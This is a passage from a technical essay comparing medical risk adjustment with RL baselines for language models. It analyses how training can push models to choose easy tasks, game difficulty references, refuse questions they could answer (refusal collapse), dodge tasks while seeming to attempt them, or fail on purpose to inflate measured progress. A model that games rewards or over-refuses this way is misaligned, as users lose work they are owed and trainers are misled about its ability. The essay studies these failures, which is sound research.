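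*The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) compares hospitals within New York between 1991 and 1999. In the year after the state first named a hospital as having unusually high mortality, that hospital did about five fewer bypass operations a month, or 10% of the average volume. The whole loss was among low-risk patients, and the number of high-risk patients did not change significantly, whereas it should have fallen if surgeons had become afraid of hard cases. The hospital's risk-adjusted death rate then fell by 1.2 percentage points. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, because hospitals tend to do better after an unusually bad period. The comparison also can't detect avoidance by every hospital in the state at once, since it only measures how named hospitals changed relative to the others.

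The most direct study of surgeons is by Glance, Dick and colleagues (2008), summarised in *Cardiac surgeons are not reluctant to treat high-risk cardiac patients*. They examined 57,150 bypass patients treated by 189 New York surgeons between 1997 and 1999. Higher-risk patients tended to have better surgeons, even within the same hospital, but the difference was small. The surgeon's ratio of observed to expected deaths was on average 0.034 lower for a patient with a 15% risk of death than for one with a 5% risk.

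This is good evidence that the best surgeons were not leaving high-risk operations to others. It is weaker evidence about patients who never had an operation, because the database contains only completed operations, and comparing surgeons would not show whether they all turned away the same kinds of patients. The study also measures quality by the same ratio that selection can distort, so a surgeon who was good at spotting and avoiding hidden risk would count as high-quality.

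Some avoidance may help patients. Dranove and colleagues note that weaker surgeons have a reason to avoid the sick even if the adjustment is perfect. Suppose a surgeon matches the state average on patients with a 1% risk but loses 9% of patients with a predicted risk of 6%. The surgeon's ratio of actual to predicted deaths is 1 with only low-risk patients and 1.5 with only high-risk ones. Choosing low-risk patients hides this weakness, but the high-risk patients are better off with another surgeon if one will accept them. Two trainees in *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons' Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery* similarly said that fear of the consequences had stopped some less experienced surgeons from making reckless decisions.

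Together, the studies suggest that bypass surgery shifted moderately towards healthier patients in the early 1990s. They don't show that New York's surgeons abandoned high-risk patients, and the evidence that the sickest patients were harmed comes mainly from one comparison of two states with the others.

### Severity that the records miss

Suppose two patients have the same recorded risk factors, so the state's formula gives each a 6% risk of death. The surgeon examines them and can tell that the first really has a 3% risk and the second a 9% risk, perhaps because the second is frail or has badly damaged arteries. Operating with the same skill, the surgeon would have three deaths among a hundred patients like the first and nine among a hundred like the second. The formula predicts six deaths in each group, so the ratio of actual to expected deaths would be 0.5 for the first group and 1.5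 for the second.

There is some direct evidence that surgeons consider risks the formulas leave out. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* describes a British unit where 12.8% of the patients referred for heart surgery did not have an operation. Surgeons considered two-thirds of the patients they rejected too risky. Many of the rejected patients had low scores on EuroSCORE, a standard formula for the risk of heart surgery, so the surgeons must have been relying on something else. They weren't necessarily protecting their records, because an operation can also be bad for the patient, and nobody knows how these patients would have fared with surgery.

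The largest measured example comes from health insurance. In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers to cover older people, and it pays more for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that Medicare Advantage members tend to cost less than other people with the same risk scores, even before insurers manage their care. The commission projects that this will add $57 billion to payments in 2026, about 11% of what the same people would cost in traditional Medicare.

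This can happen without insurers rejecting anyone. People who rarely go to the doctor may be more willing to accept a plan's limited choice of hospitals, and a plan can offer benefits that appeal less to people with high costs. Surgeons' records can shift in the same way if patients or their cardiologists choose the surgeon.

### Recording patients as sicker than they are

A provider can also improve its results by recording patients as higher-risk than they are, without changing which patients it treats. The surgeon in the earlier example had five deaths when the formula predicted four. If the hospital overstated every patient's risk by 10%, the expected number would rise to 4.4 and the ratio of actual to expected deaths would fall from 1.25 to 1.14.

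Medicare Advantage gives insurers a strong reason to record more diagnoses, since each one can raise the payment. MedPAC estimates that members' risk scores in 2026 will be about 10% higher than the scores of similar people in traditional Medicare. The government cuts all the scores by 5.9% to compensate, but they remain about 4% too high, which adds $22 billion to payments. Some insurers submit false diagnoses, but others keep fuller records than doctors in traditional Medicare, who often have no reason to list every condition. Fuller records raise spending just as false diagnoses do, because the payment formula was fitted to traditional Medicare's less complete records.

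The size of these figures is disputed. *MedPAC – with a grain of salt* (Buck, 2026), a memo for an industry group, the Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of the government agency that runs Medicare, which puts the difference in recording at only 1.5% to 2%. Even this estimate puts insurers' scores above those in traditional Medicare. The USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC findings versus the insurance industry* describes the industry's response as an advocacy campaign to discredit the commission.

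A better formula can help. Between 2024 and 2026, the government phased in a new risk model designed to be less sensitive to differences in recording. MedPAC estimates that this narrowed the gap by 2.9 percentage points in each of the three years. The flat 5.9% cut is much cruder because insurers differ widely. In 2024, eight organisations had scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare's, while 16% of members were in plans whose excess was smaller than the cut. Careful insurers therefore lose money to aggressive ones, which can use their higher payments to offer more benefits and attract more members.

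### Small caseloads

Even with perfect records, a surgeon's ratio depends heavily on luck. The surgeons in Glance and colleagues' study averaged about 300 operations and 6.7 deaths each over three years. If they had all been equally good, about one in eight would still have had ten or more deaths by chance, a ratio of at least 1.5, and about one in ten would have had three or fewer, a ratio below 0.5.

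Dranove and colleagues argue that this noise also discourages surgeons from accepting hard cases. A very bad rating can ruin a surgeon's reputation, while a very good one helps less, so a cautious surgeon avoids patients who make the rating less predictable. A patient with a 10% risk of death does this more than one with a 1% risk. If a surgeon has had four deaths when four were expected, one more would raise the ratio of actual to expected deaths to between 1.2 and 1.25 with either patient, but that death is ten times as likely with the riskier one. If the riskier patient survives, the ratio falls only to 0.98.

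Over a whole career, however, treating high-risk patients makes a surgeon's ratio steadier, because the ratio is based on more expected deaths. In the earlier example, surgeon B treated mostly high-risk patients and had ten expected deaths, while surgeon A had four. If both were of average skill, the standard deviation of the ratio would be about 0.31 for B and 0.49 for A. Surgeons who worry about the next patient therefore have more reason to avoid hard cases than surgeons who think about their long-term record.

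New York tries to limit the noise by combining three years of results for each surgeon. As Zhang explains, it leaves out surgeons with fewer than 200 operations in that time and publishes a 95% confidence interval for the rest. The results can still be noisy. At a death rate of 2.2%, a surgeon with 200 operations has 4.4 expected deaths, so one death changes the ratio of observed to expected deaths by 0.23.

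### A direct test in job training

Surgical report cards introduced publication and risk adjustment together, so it is hard to tell what the adjustment did. A US job-training programme provides a better test, because the government repeatedly changed the adjustment while the programme continued. *Curbing cream-skimming* (Courty, Kim and Marschke, 2008) studied the programme's results from 1993 to 1998. More than 620 local agencies ran the training and had room for only 1% to 3% of eligible people. The government judged the agencies largely by the share of trainees who had a job 13 weeks after leaving. Agencies could therefore do well by "cream-skimming", or picking the people most likely to find work anyway.

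To discourage this, the government lowered an agency's target if it enrolled people who were harder to place:

target = base level − Σ (weight × share of trainees with that characteristic)

In 1992–93, the weight for people who had not finished high school was 0.184. An agency that trained only such people had a target 18.4 percentage points lower than an otherwise identical agency that trained none. By 1998–99 the weight had fallen to 0.066. The government recalculated the weights every two years from past results. They changed partly because the characteristics overlapped and the list of characteristics kept changing. Courty and colleagues therefore treat the changes as unrelated to what any one agency wanted.

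Agencies responded to the weights. When a subgroup's weight rose by one standard deviation, or about 0.13, its share of an agency's trainees rose by 0.1 percentage points compared with other subgroups. That is a substantial change, since the average subgroup made up only about 0.3% of trainees. The subgroup's employment rate also fell by about two points, probably because agencies had been taking its most employable members first and had to accept weaker candidates when they enrolled more. The adjustment reduced selection between subgroups, but agencies still selected within them, using information the formula didn't include.

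But the weights on a second target, trainees' earnings, had no clear effect on enrolment. When Courty and colleagues left out welfare recipients, about 40% of the trainees, the effect of the employment weights was no longer statistically significant.

They also argue that selection within subgroups matters much less than selection between them, because the two-point fall is tiny compared with the standard deviation of employment rates across subgroups, which is 43 points. This comparison is misleading because at least three-quarters of those rates are exactly 0% or 100%, as happens when a subgroup has only one or two trainees at an agency, and chance alone would then produce a spread of about that size. In the abstract of the published version, Courty, Kim and Marschke (2011) say only that a "residual potential" for selection within subgroups remains.

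### What an adjustment needs

If doctors know things about their patients that the formula leaves out, the safest remedy is to take the choice of cases away from them. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation. A hospital judged on all its heart attack patients can't improve its record by refusing to operate on the sickest, because they still count. Heart attack patients were also the group that became better matched to hospitals. However, such a report gives less information about any one surgeon.

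Another option is to leave out the cases the formula handles worst. Some states have stopped counting heart attack patients with cardiogenic shock in their published death rates, and Leivaditis and colleagues report that doctors there became less reluctant to treat risky patients. But nobody outside the hospital then checks how well these patients do, and doctors have a reason to diagnose shock too readily.

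Judging larger units, such as hospitals instead of individual surgeons, makes the results less noisy and can encourage better matching of patients to surgeons. Zhang found no overall effect of New York's report cards on which surgeons within a hospital treated the riskiest patients. But in Manhattan and Brooklyn, where hospitals competed hardest, better surgeons treated more of these patients once hospitals' death rates were public. The effect weakened after surgeons' own rates were published, which fits the idea that good surgeons will take hard cases to help their hospital but are less willing when a death would count against their own record.

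The severity data should come from someone who gains nothing by exaggerating, or at least be open to checking. The size of the adjustment also has to be right, because the job-training agencies followed the weights whether or not they reflected real difficulty. If the adjustment is too small, hard cases remain unattractive, and if it is too large, they become profitable. Medicare Advantage has examples of both. In 2018, insurers roughly broke even on the medical costs of members with kidney failure, and may have lost money after administrative costs. By 2023, MedPAC reports, payments for these members were 12% higher than their medical costs.

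## Does the adjustment survive when the model chooses its own task?

The usual form of the adjustment fails when the model chooses its own task. If a group can contain attempts at different tasks, training rewards the model for choosing easy ones. A trainer can prevent this by comparing only attempts at the same task, but training then doesn't reward choosing one task over another. Comparing each result with an outside estimate of the task's difficulty can reward the model for choosing hard tasks, but it also rewards choosing tasks that are easier than the estimate suggests.

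### Choosing a task and doing it

Suppose a prompt lists several tasks, such as open bugs in a program, and the model picks one and attempts it. Write q(c) for the probability that it picks task c, and p(c) for its success rate on that task. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is

J = Σ q(c) p(c)

Both q and p depend on the model's parameters, so the gradient has two parts:

∇J = Σ q(c) ∇p(c) + Σ p(c) ∇q(c)

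The ∇p(c) term comes from doing tasks better, and the ∇q(c) term comes from choosing tasks with higher success rates. When the trainer draws the prompts, the second term is zero, which is why easy prompts had no advantage earlier.

The direction of an attempt splits in the same way, into ∇ log q(c) for the choice and ∇ log π(y | c) for the work that follows. Suppose the trainer subtracts a baseline b(c) that may differ from task to task. The earlier proof applies to the work on each task, so the baseline drops out of the doing part. It stays in the choosing part, and the average update becomes

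Σ q(c) ∇p(c) + Σ (p(c) − b(c)) ∇q(c)

The probabilities q(c) add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and a baseline that is the same for every task has no effect on the average policy gradient. Letting the baseline differ between tasks generally changes that average, as Thomas and Brunskill (2017) point out in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines*.

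Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the point with a football match. Alice plays badly with a group of strangers, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is very good. A baseline that allows for Megan's skill rightly gives Alice little credit for the win, since Alice had no influence over that skill. But if Alice had picked Megan for her team, the same baseline would also take away the credit for picking well.

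Mesnard and colleagues also give a correction for baselines that do depend on the action. It works only if every action is still possible given the information the baseline uses. Knowing which task the model picked rules out every attempt at the other tasks, so the correction doesn't apply here. A trainer who adjusts for the difficulty of the chosen task therefore changes which tasks the model learns to choose, and has to decide whether they want that change.

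### One easy task and one hard one

Suppose the model can choose between the easy and hard prompts from before, which have success rates of 0.9 and 0.2. It picks the easy one with probability q, which starts at 0.5. The table shows the average advantage of an attempt at each task under three baselines. The last column shows the gradient with respect to the log-odds of picking the easy task, the only number being adjusted. This gradient is q(1 − q), here 0.25, times the easy task's average advantage minus the hard task's.

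| Baseline | Easy task | Hard task | Push on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over both tasks (0.55) | +0.35 | −0.35 | 0.175 towards the easy task |
| Average for the chosen task (0.9 or 0.2) | 0 | 0 | None |
| Reference success rate (0.95 or 0.10) | −0.05 | +0.10 | 0.0375 towards the hard task |

### A group formed before the choice

If the prompt is the list of tasks, a GRPO or RLOO group mixes attempts at the easy task with attempts at the hard one, and its mean reward is about 0.55. On average, choosing the easy task then scores 0.35 above the baseline, and choosing the hard one scores 0.35 below it. The same figures were harmless when the trainer drew the prompts, but here training on them makes the model more likely to choose the easy task.

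The two advantages differ by 0.7, exactly as much as the two success rates, so the bonus for easy tasks returns in full. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bonus, because it divides every advantage in the group by the same number.

The preference also reinforces itself. The doing part of the update for each task is q(c)∇p(c), so a model that picks the hard task 5% of the time gets a tenth of the practice on it that it got when it picked it 50% of the time. With enough practice, the model might have learned to solve the hard task 95% of the time and earned more reward than it could from the easy one, but it may stop choosing the hard task long before then.

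The algorithm is working correctly, because the reward counted only successes and a model that always picks the easy task succeeds 90% of the time instead of 55%. If a success were worth ten points on the hard task and one on the easy task, the average rewards would be 2 and 0.9, and the same baseline would push the model towards the hard task. A trainer who knows what each task is worth can therefore put that value into the reward without changing the baseline.

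### A group formed after the choice

The trainer can instead let the model pick a task and then compare only attempts at that task. The average advantage is then zero on both tasks, so on average training doesn't push the model toward either one. If the model names its task at the start, the part of the update direction that comes from the choice is the same for every attempt in the group. Each attempt's part is weighted by its advantage, and the advantages add up to zero, so these parts cancel exactly within every group.

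Training therefore gives the model no incentive to choose easy tasks or hard ones, so it doesn't correct an existing preference for easy tasks. Extra points for valuable tasks don't change this, because they raise the average reward and the baseline equally. If success on the hard task is worth ten points, for example, both are 2. Similarly, a surgeon judged only against their own past results with similar patients would have nothing to gain or lose by turning a patient away.

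How the trainer forms the groups also affects how much the model learns about each task. The cleanest method is to run eight new attempts at whichever task the model picks. It takes less compute to give the model the whole list eight times and group the attempts by the task it picked, but an attempt alone in its group has a reward equal to the group mean, so its advantage is zero. If advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, the update for doing a task better is on average only 29% of its full size when the model picks that task 10% of the time, and 86% when it picks the task 90% of the time.

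Length weighting can break the exact cancellation. GRPO's division by length gives short attempts more influence on the choice than long ones. If correct attempts at a task have length L₊ and wrong ones L₋, the average contribution to its choosing part is

p(1 − p)(1/L₊ − 1/L₋)

instead of zero. Suppose correct attempts take 100 tokens on the easy task and 1,000 on the hard one, and wrong attempts take twice as long in both cases. The contribution is then 0.00045 for the easy task and 0.00008 for the hard one, so training again favours the easy task. If lengths were the same on both tasks, it would favour the hard one, because its outcomes vary more. Neither effect has anything to do with which task is better to choose. Dr. GRPO avoids the problem.

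An experiment on a related choice suggests that length weighting can matter a great deal. In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each answer with a token that commits it to a short answer or to long reasoning. Each group contained eight attempts at one mathematics problem and could mix both types. With the usual division by length, long answers almost disappeared within 120 updates, even on hard problems. Fang and colleagues attribute this to long answers updating the first token much more weakly than short ones did.

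They then gave the first token a fixed weight of 1/1000, whatever the answer's length. It already had that weight in a thousand-token answer, so the fix worked by removing the dependence on length, not by increasing the weight. The trained model used long reasoning more often on harder benchmarks: on every problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, 52% of MATH-500 and 13% of GSM8K.

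The accuracy of long answers fell late in training. Fang and colleagues explain that the model was now giving easier problems short answers, so only the hard ones still got long reasoning.

### A reference success rate

To make hard tasks attractive, the trainer needs a standard that doesn't come from the model's own attempts. Suppose other models solve the easy task 95% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. Our model's success rates are 0.9 and 0.2, so it does slightly worse than expected on the easy task and better than expected on the hard one. Training now pushes it towards the hard task, and the average update is the gradient of

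Σ q(c) (p(c) − r(c))

where r(c) is the reference success rate, which stays fixed. The model learns to choose the tasks on which it beats the reference by the widest margin. This comes closest to medical risk adjustment.

It also has the same weakness. If the reference for the easy task were 0.75 instead of 0.95, choosing that task would earn +0.15 and the model would prefer it again, as it would with any reference below 0.80. An error in the reference directly changes the reward for choosing the task, whereas it would only add noise if the trainer assigned the task.

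A reference for a whole category can also be wrong for tasks within it. Suppose the reference of 0.10 covers a class of hard tasks, and the model succeeds at 35% of one half and 5% of the other, so its average is still 0.20. If the model can tell the two halves apart before choosing, it can earn +0.25 instead of +0.10 by taking only tasks from the first half, without improving at any of them. The surgeon gains in the same way if he or she can recognise which patients with a predicted risk of 6% have an actual risk of 3%. A model usually has the full text of a task when it chooses, while the reference may be only a number for the category.

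Tasks that nobody can solve cause a different problem. Their reference rate is 0, so a model that fails at them gets an average advantage of 0, which is better than the −0.05 our model gets on the easy task. A model that falls short of the reference on every solvable task would therefore get its highest average advantage by choosing an impossible one.

*Diagon* (2026), which simulates a labour market for AI agents, adjusts pay for difficulty. It prices a task at five times what the model Sonnet 4.6 typically spends on it, divided by the task's success rate. A ten-cent task with a success rate of one half therefore pays a dollar for success. When two tasks cost the same, an agent's expected pay for each is proportional to the agent's own success rate divided by the success rate used in the price. This is a ratio of observed to expected successes, and in our example it is 0.95 for the easy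 task and 2 for the hard one.

Division magnifies errors in the reference on hard tasks. If the reference for the hard task were 0.05 instead of 0.10, the ratio would double to 4, while subtraction would add only 0.05 to the advantage. Division makes sense in *Diagon*, which needs prices that can cover an agent's costs, but a trainer with rough estimates of difficulty has reason to prefer subtraction.

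An agent's private knowledge about tasks can be useful. *MarketBench* (2026) models a market in which agents declare which tasks they can solve and are paid only if they succeed. The declarations are valuable because they give information about particular tasks that isn't in average success rates. Whether this knowledge helps depends on whether the reward for choosing a task reflects what the buyer wants.

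### Grouping search agents by how often they search

*Stratified GRPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest tested method to forming groups after the model has made its choice. Zhu and colleagues trained models to answer questions using a search engine, letting the model decide how many times to search. They sort the eight attempts at each question by number of searches and compare each attempt only with others that have the same number. They argue that comparing an attempt with no searches to one with three is "apples-to-oranges".

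Their argument starts from a simple decomposition:

reward − group mean = (reward − stratum mean) + (stratum mean − group mean)

A stratum is the set of attempts with the same number of searches. Zhu and colleagues call the second bracket "cross-stratum bias" because it adds the same amount to every attempt in a stratum, however good the attempt was. They prove that removing this bias never increases the variance of the advantages, and reduces the variance whenever the strata have different means.

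Lower variance in the advantages is no use if the part removed was worth learning from. Write q(k) for the probability that the model makes k searches, μₖ for the average reward of those attempts and σₖ for its standard deviation. Theorem 3 of the paper gives the average update under stratification, which also divides by the standard deviation of each stratum. Apart from a small constant added for numerical stability, it is

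Σ (q(k)/σₖ) ∇μₖ

The true gradient of the average reward is Σ q(k)∇μₖ + Σ μₖ∇q(k). Stratification keeps a reweighted version of the first term, which trains the model to search and answer better, but drops the second, which trains it to choose how often to search. This happens at the step in the appendix proof "where the structural part of the gradient is eliminated".

The missing part is exactly what the "bias" would have supplied. A lemma in the same appendix shows that the average direction of attempts with k searches is ∇ log q(k). If μ is the average reward over all attempts, the second bracket therefore contributes

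Σ q(k) (μₖ − μ) ∇ log q(k) = Σ μₖ ∇q(k)

on average in a large group. Zhu and colleagues also describe their advantages as globally unbiased, but by this they mean that the advantages average zero. That doesn't make the update an unbiased estimate of the gradient of average reward.

Suppose that on some question, attempts with one search succeed 20% of the time and attempts with three searches succeed 60%. The question is the same, so the difference can't come from choosing an easier one. It is evidence that searching more helps, and stratification discards it. Ignoring differences between strata is much easier to justify when the strata are different tasks, because a higher success rate may then only mean that the task was easier.

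In practice, Stratified GRPO keeps some of this evidence. Strata with very few attempts give noisy advantages, so Zhu and colleagues blend the stratified advantage with the ordinary GRPO advantage. The ordinary advantage gets a weight of 40% for the base model and 20% for the instruct model, a version already trained to follow instructions. Training therefore still pushes the model towards the more successful number of searches, though less strongly. Both models have three billion parameters. The table shows their average scores, in percent, on seven question-answering benchmarks.

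| Model | GRPO | Stratified advantages only | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.3 | 36.7 | 41.6 |
| Instruct | 29.2 | 39.9 | 40.5 |

The largest gain, 11.3 points, is on the instruct model. Most of it comes from stratification alone, but ordinary GRPO collapsed during training on this model, so part of the gain comes from avoiding a failed run. On the base model, where GRPO didn't collapse, more than half of the 8.3-point gain appears only when the stratified advantage is combined with the ordinary one. The improvement is mostly on questions that require several facts. On Bamboogle, one of the benchmarks with such questions, the base model's score rose from 12.9% to 42.7%, while its scores on the three benchmarks of simpler questions changed by less than a point.

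Models trained with the blend made about 2.5 searches per question, compared with about one for the base model under GRPO. Zhu and colleagues conclude that cross-stratum bias had kept GRPO from exploring longer searches. A likely mechanism is that a model is at first bad at using several searches, so GRPO trains it to stop searching before it has learned to use them well. Weakening the training pressure on how many searches to make gives the model time to improve, and the remaining pressure then favours more searches.

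Fang and colleagues saw something similar when they raised the weight of the first token from 0.001 to 0.5. The model soon assigned problems to long reasoning based on its early accuracy, including some it could have learned to answer briefly. If this explanation is right, Stratified GRPO works because it slows the choice, and the term it reduces is useful later in training.

Some earlier reinforcement learning methods worked for a different reason from the one given. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined the code behind several methods that had reported faster learning from action-dependent baselines. The improvement came from bias that the code had introduced by accident, not from the intended unbiased reduction in variance.

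### When the trainer assigns the strategy

A trainer can also take the choice away from the model and so compare only similar responses. *ARC* (Tong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this for customer-service agents that use software tools. Such an agent can answer directly, ask for missing information, report progress while it works, or confirm the request before doing something irreversible. Often more than one of these styles is reasonable, but a reward model may score one higher than another of equal quality. GRPO would then teach the agent to prefer the higher-scoring style.

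ARC adds an instruction to each training prompt telling the model which of the four strategies to use, and each group contains only attempts that received the same instruction. The strategy is now part of the prompt, so the ordinary proof applies and the baseline removes nothing from the gradient for that prompt. In a simplified model, Tong and colleagues show that this removes the variance between strategies from the advantages, leaving only the variance within each strategy. After training, they remove the instructions and the model chooses its own strategy.

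Adding ARC to GRPO raised the average score of an eight-billion-parameter model from 28.1 to 33.5 across ten measures. The largest gains were in simulated customer service. On the airline tasks in tau-bench, where agents use tools to help customers, the score rose from 31.3% to 44.0%. Adding ARC to PPO raised the average by only 1.1 points, and adding it to DAPO raised it by 1.3.

The grouping may not account for all of the improvement. ARC's objective also includes a bonus for varied output. Its instructions also hint at how to respond, because two other language models chose a plausible strategy for each example after seeing a reference response. The plain GRPO runs used the same examples without these instructions.

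One test does support the grouping. When Tong and colleagues left out the instruction from a random 20% of cases during training, more attempts in a group strayed from the intended strategy, and the average tau-bench score fell from 47.0% to 35.0%.

ARC never lets the model choose its strategy during training, so it never rewards the model for choosing well. The final model scored 41.7% on the customer-service tests without instructions, 39.9% with the instruction that matched the case, and 39.6% with a random one. If a random strategy does about as well as a matched one, scores on these benchmarks may not depend much on the choice, and they can't show that the model has learned to choose. Similarly, assigning patients by rota stops surgeons from avoiding hard cases, but it doesn't teach them which cases to pass on to a colleague.

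### Experiments on task choice

No published experiment seems to use group-relative advantages to train a language model to choose among tasks of known difficulty. The derivation above gives clear predictions, and a small model would be enough to test them. The trainer would train one copy of the model with each of the three baselines, offer each copy pairs of tasks with measured success rates, and record how often it picks the harder task. Testing every copy on assigned tasks as well would separate changes in choice from changes in skill.

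The closest experiment on choosing goals uses a different training method. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 248 million parameters in a text game about picking up objects, growing plants and raising animals. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, 16% only required picking something up, and 0.1% required raising a carnivore, the hardest kind of goal. An agent that picked goals at random would therefore spend most of its time on impossible ones.

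MAGELLAN picks goals by learning progress, which is the change in the model's estimated success rate over recent training. A goal the model always reaches and a goal it can never reach both score zero. In our example, the easy task would score zero if its success rate stayed at 0.9, and the hard task would score 0.1 if its rate rose from 0.2 to 0.3. The estimates come from a second copy of the language model, trained to predict success from the text of the goal, so they carry over to similar goals. Some picks are random, and their share falls from 100% to 20% during training.

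Over eight runs of 500,000 attempts each, MAGELLAN was the only method to reach 90% success in every category without help from experts. Neither random picking nor tracking progress separately for each goal reached that level. A version with expert-made categories learned faster because it could quickly set aside the impossible goals as a group.

Gaven and colleagues did not test a selector that follows success alone, so the experiment doesn't measure how strongly such a selector would have favoured easy goals. But it suggests a way to avoid the problem. A separate routine selects the goals, and the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal it was given, so it gains nothing from easy goals, just as when a trainer draws the prompts. This works only if the agent can't influence its own estimated progress, for example by failing on purpose and then improving.

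Other researchers have asked models which tasks they prefer without training them on the answer. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between the tasks in 1,500 pairs, and the researchers stopped each response before the model began the chosen task. Anthropic has run similar comparisons on its Claude models. It found that Claude Opus 4 weakly preferred easier tasks, according to *do llms have stable preferences*, a LessWrong forum post. The newer Claude Mythos Preview seems to prefer harder ones. According to *Task Preferences*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about that model, its choices among 3,600 invented tasks correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other model tested.

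These preferences could come from almost any stage of training, and nobody has traced them to a choice of baseline. Picking a hard task also carries no risk if the model will not have to complete it. The same comparisons would be more informative if researchers ran them before and after training with different baselines and made the model do the tasks it picked.

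## Does comparing attempts stop a model refusing or dodging hard questions?

Comparing attempts at the same question does not by itself stop a model from refusing hard questions. A refusal counts as an attempt, and training reinforces whichever attempts score above the group's average. If refusing scores better than a probable mistake, the model learns to refuse. The trainer may want this, since "I don't know" is often better than a wrong answer. But the model can also start refusing questions it could have answered, and a gap in the scoring can let it dodge tasks while appearing to attempt them.

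### When refusing pays

Suppose a correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −λ and a refusal 0, so that λ sets how bad a mistake is. If the model would answer correctly with probability p, its average score for answering is

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

This is positive only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 0.5 when λ = 1 and about 0.82 when λ = 4.5.

| Chance of being right | Average score for answering, λ = 1 | Average score for answering, λ = 4.5 |
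|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.40 | −2.85 |
| 0.7 | +0.40 | −0.65 |
| 0.9 | +0.80 | +0.45 |

A per-prompt baseline doesn't change this threshold. Refusing is like choosing a task that always scores zero, and a baseline shared by the whole group cancels out of the average update, as it did when the model chose between an easy and a hard task. Suppose a group of eight contains three correct answers, two wrong ones and three refusals. With λ = 1, the group mean is 0.125, so each refusal has an advantage of −0.125 and becomes less likely. With λ = 4.5, the mean is −0.75, so each refusal has an advantage of +0.75 and becomes more likely. A refusal has a positive advantage exactly when the share of correct answers among the answers given is below λ/(1 + λ). Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't change the advantage's sign.

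If the reward only separates correct answers from everything else, a refusal scores the same as a mistake, so answering is better than refusing whenever the model has any chance of being right. When Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with such a reward in *TruthRL*, its refusals almost disappeared.

### Warranted refusal and avoidance

A refusal is warranted if the model's chance of being right is below the threshold, which depends on λ. Otherwise, the model is avoiding a question it should have answered. A model with a 70% chance of being right should answer a trivia question with λ = 1, but should refuse if the penalty for a mistake is 4.5 times the reward for a correct answer.

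The usual figures don't show whether a model refused questions it could have answered. Its accuracy on the questions it does answer rises when it refuses the hard ones, just as fewer of a surgeon's patients die when the surgeon turns away the sickest. A model can also get a low error rate by answering almost nothing. The direct test is to make the model answer the questions it refused and count how many it gets right.

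Some products depend on a model declining when it should. Tab, a model from the software company Cursor, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows a suggestion only when it is confident enough. Cursor reported that a new version, trained by reinforcement learning on which suggestions users accepted, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the new version mostly dropped suggestions that users would have rejected.

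### How refusal can spread

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can produce a model that refuses everything, even though in theory a trainer could set λ so that the model refuses exactly when its chance of being right is below the threshold.

If a model has a separate adjustable number for each question, training raises the chance of answering questions above the threshold and lowers it for the others, and the model ends up close to the ideal rule. In a real language model, however, all questions share the same parameters, so an update from one question also changes how likely the model is to answer others.

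In their experiments' training mix, the model's success rate is between 15% and 35% on 80% of the questions and at least 90% on the other 20%. At typical rates of 25% and 95%, with λ = 4.5, answering a hard question scores −3.125 on average and answering an easy one scores +0.725. Weighted by their shares of the mix, these scores come to −2.5 and +0.145. If the model cannot yet tell hard questions from easy ones well, the downward push on its general willingness to answer is about 17 times as strong as the upward one.

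Refusing everything also looks like progress. In this example, answering everything scores −2.36 on average, refusing everything scores 0, and the ideal policy of answering only the easy questions scores 0.145. A model that goes from answering everything to refusing everything therefore makes 94% of the possible improvement, and a trainer who watches only the average reward sees it rise steadily.

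Two forces might bring the model back. The easy questions still reward answering, and trainers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, known as the KL penalty. Che and colleagues prove that both weaken together. Write q for the model's chance of answering a question, v for the log-odds of answering, v₀ for the log-odds before training, and β for the strength of the penalty. The average push on v is

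q(1 − q) · [(1 + λ)p − λ − β(v − v₀)]

The part in brackets contains the reward and the penalty, and the factor q(1 − q) multiplies both. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The penalty grows as the model drifts from the original, but much more slowly than the factor shrinks. For a model that originally answered 95% of the time, the pull back towards answering is about 75 times weaker at an answer rate of 0.1% than at 50%. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty, so that it averages over the original model's responses, would keep the pull from fading, but standard training doesn't do this.

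In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, refusal collapse needs all of these conditions:

- Answering every training question would lose points on average, which means that the average success rate is below λ/(1 + λ).
- The decision to answer or refuse depends, for all questions, on the same confidence signal, which can only vary within fixed limits.
- The model itself refuses during training, instead of always answering and having a separate rule hide some answers later.

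The result about the speed of the collapse holds only under further conditions, including a sufficiently weak KL penalty. The model can eventually recover because it slowly learns to favour the questions it can answer, but recovery may take far longer than a normal training run.

### Any penalty can act like a penalty of one

GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a separate problem once answers become rare. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight is an answer and the other seven are refusals. If the answer is wrong and the penalty λ is 4.5, the group mean is −0.5625 and the standard deviation is about 1.49, so the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65. The advantage is the same with λ = 1 or λ = 9, because the mean and the standard deviation grow in proportion to λ. A correct answer gets +2.65.

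When the chance of answering is well below 1/G, almost every group with any answers has just one. The average push towards answering is then approximately proportional to

p√(G − 1) − (1 − p)√(G − 1) = (2p − 1)√(G − 1)

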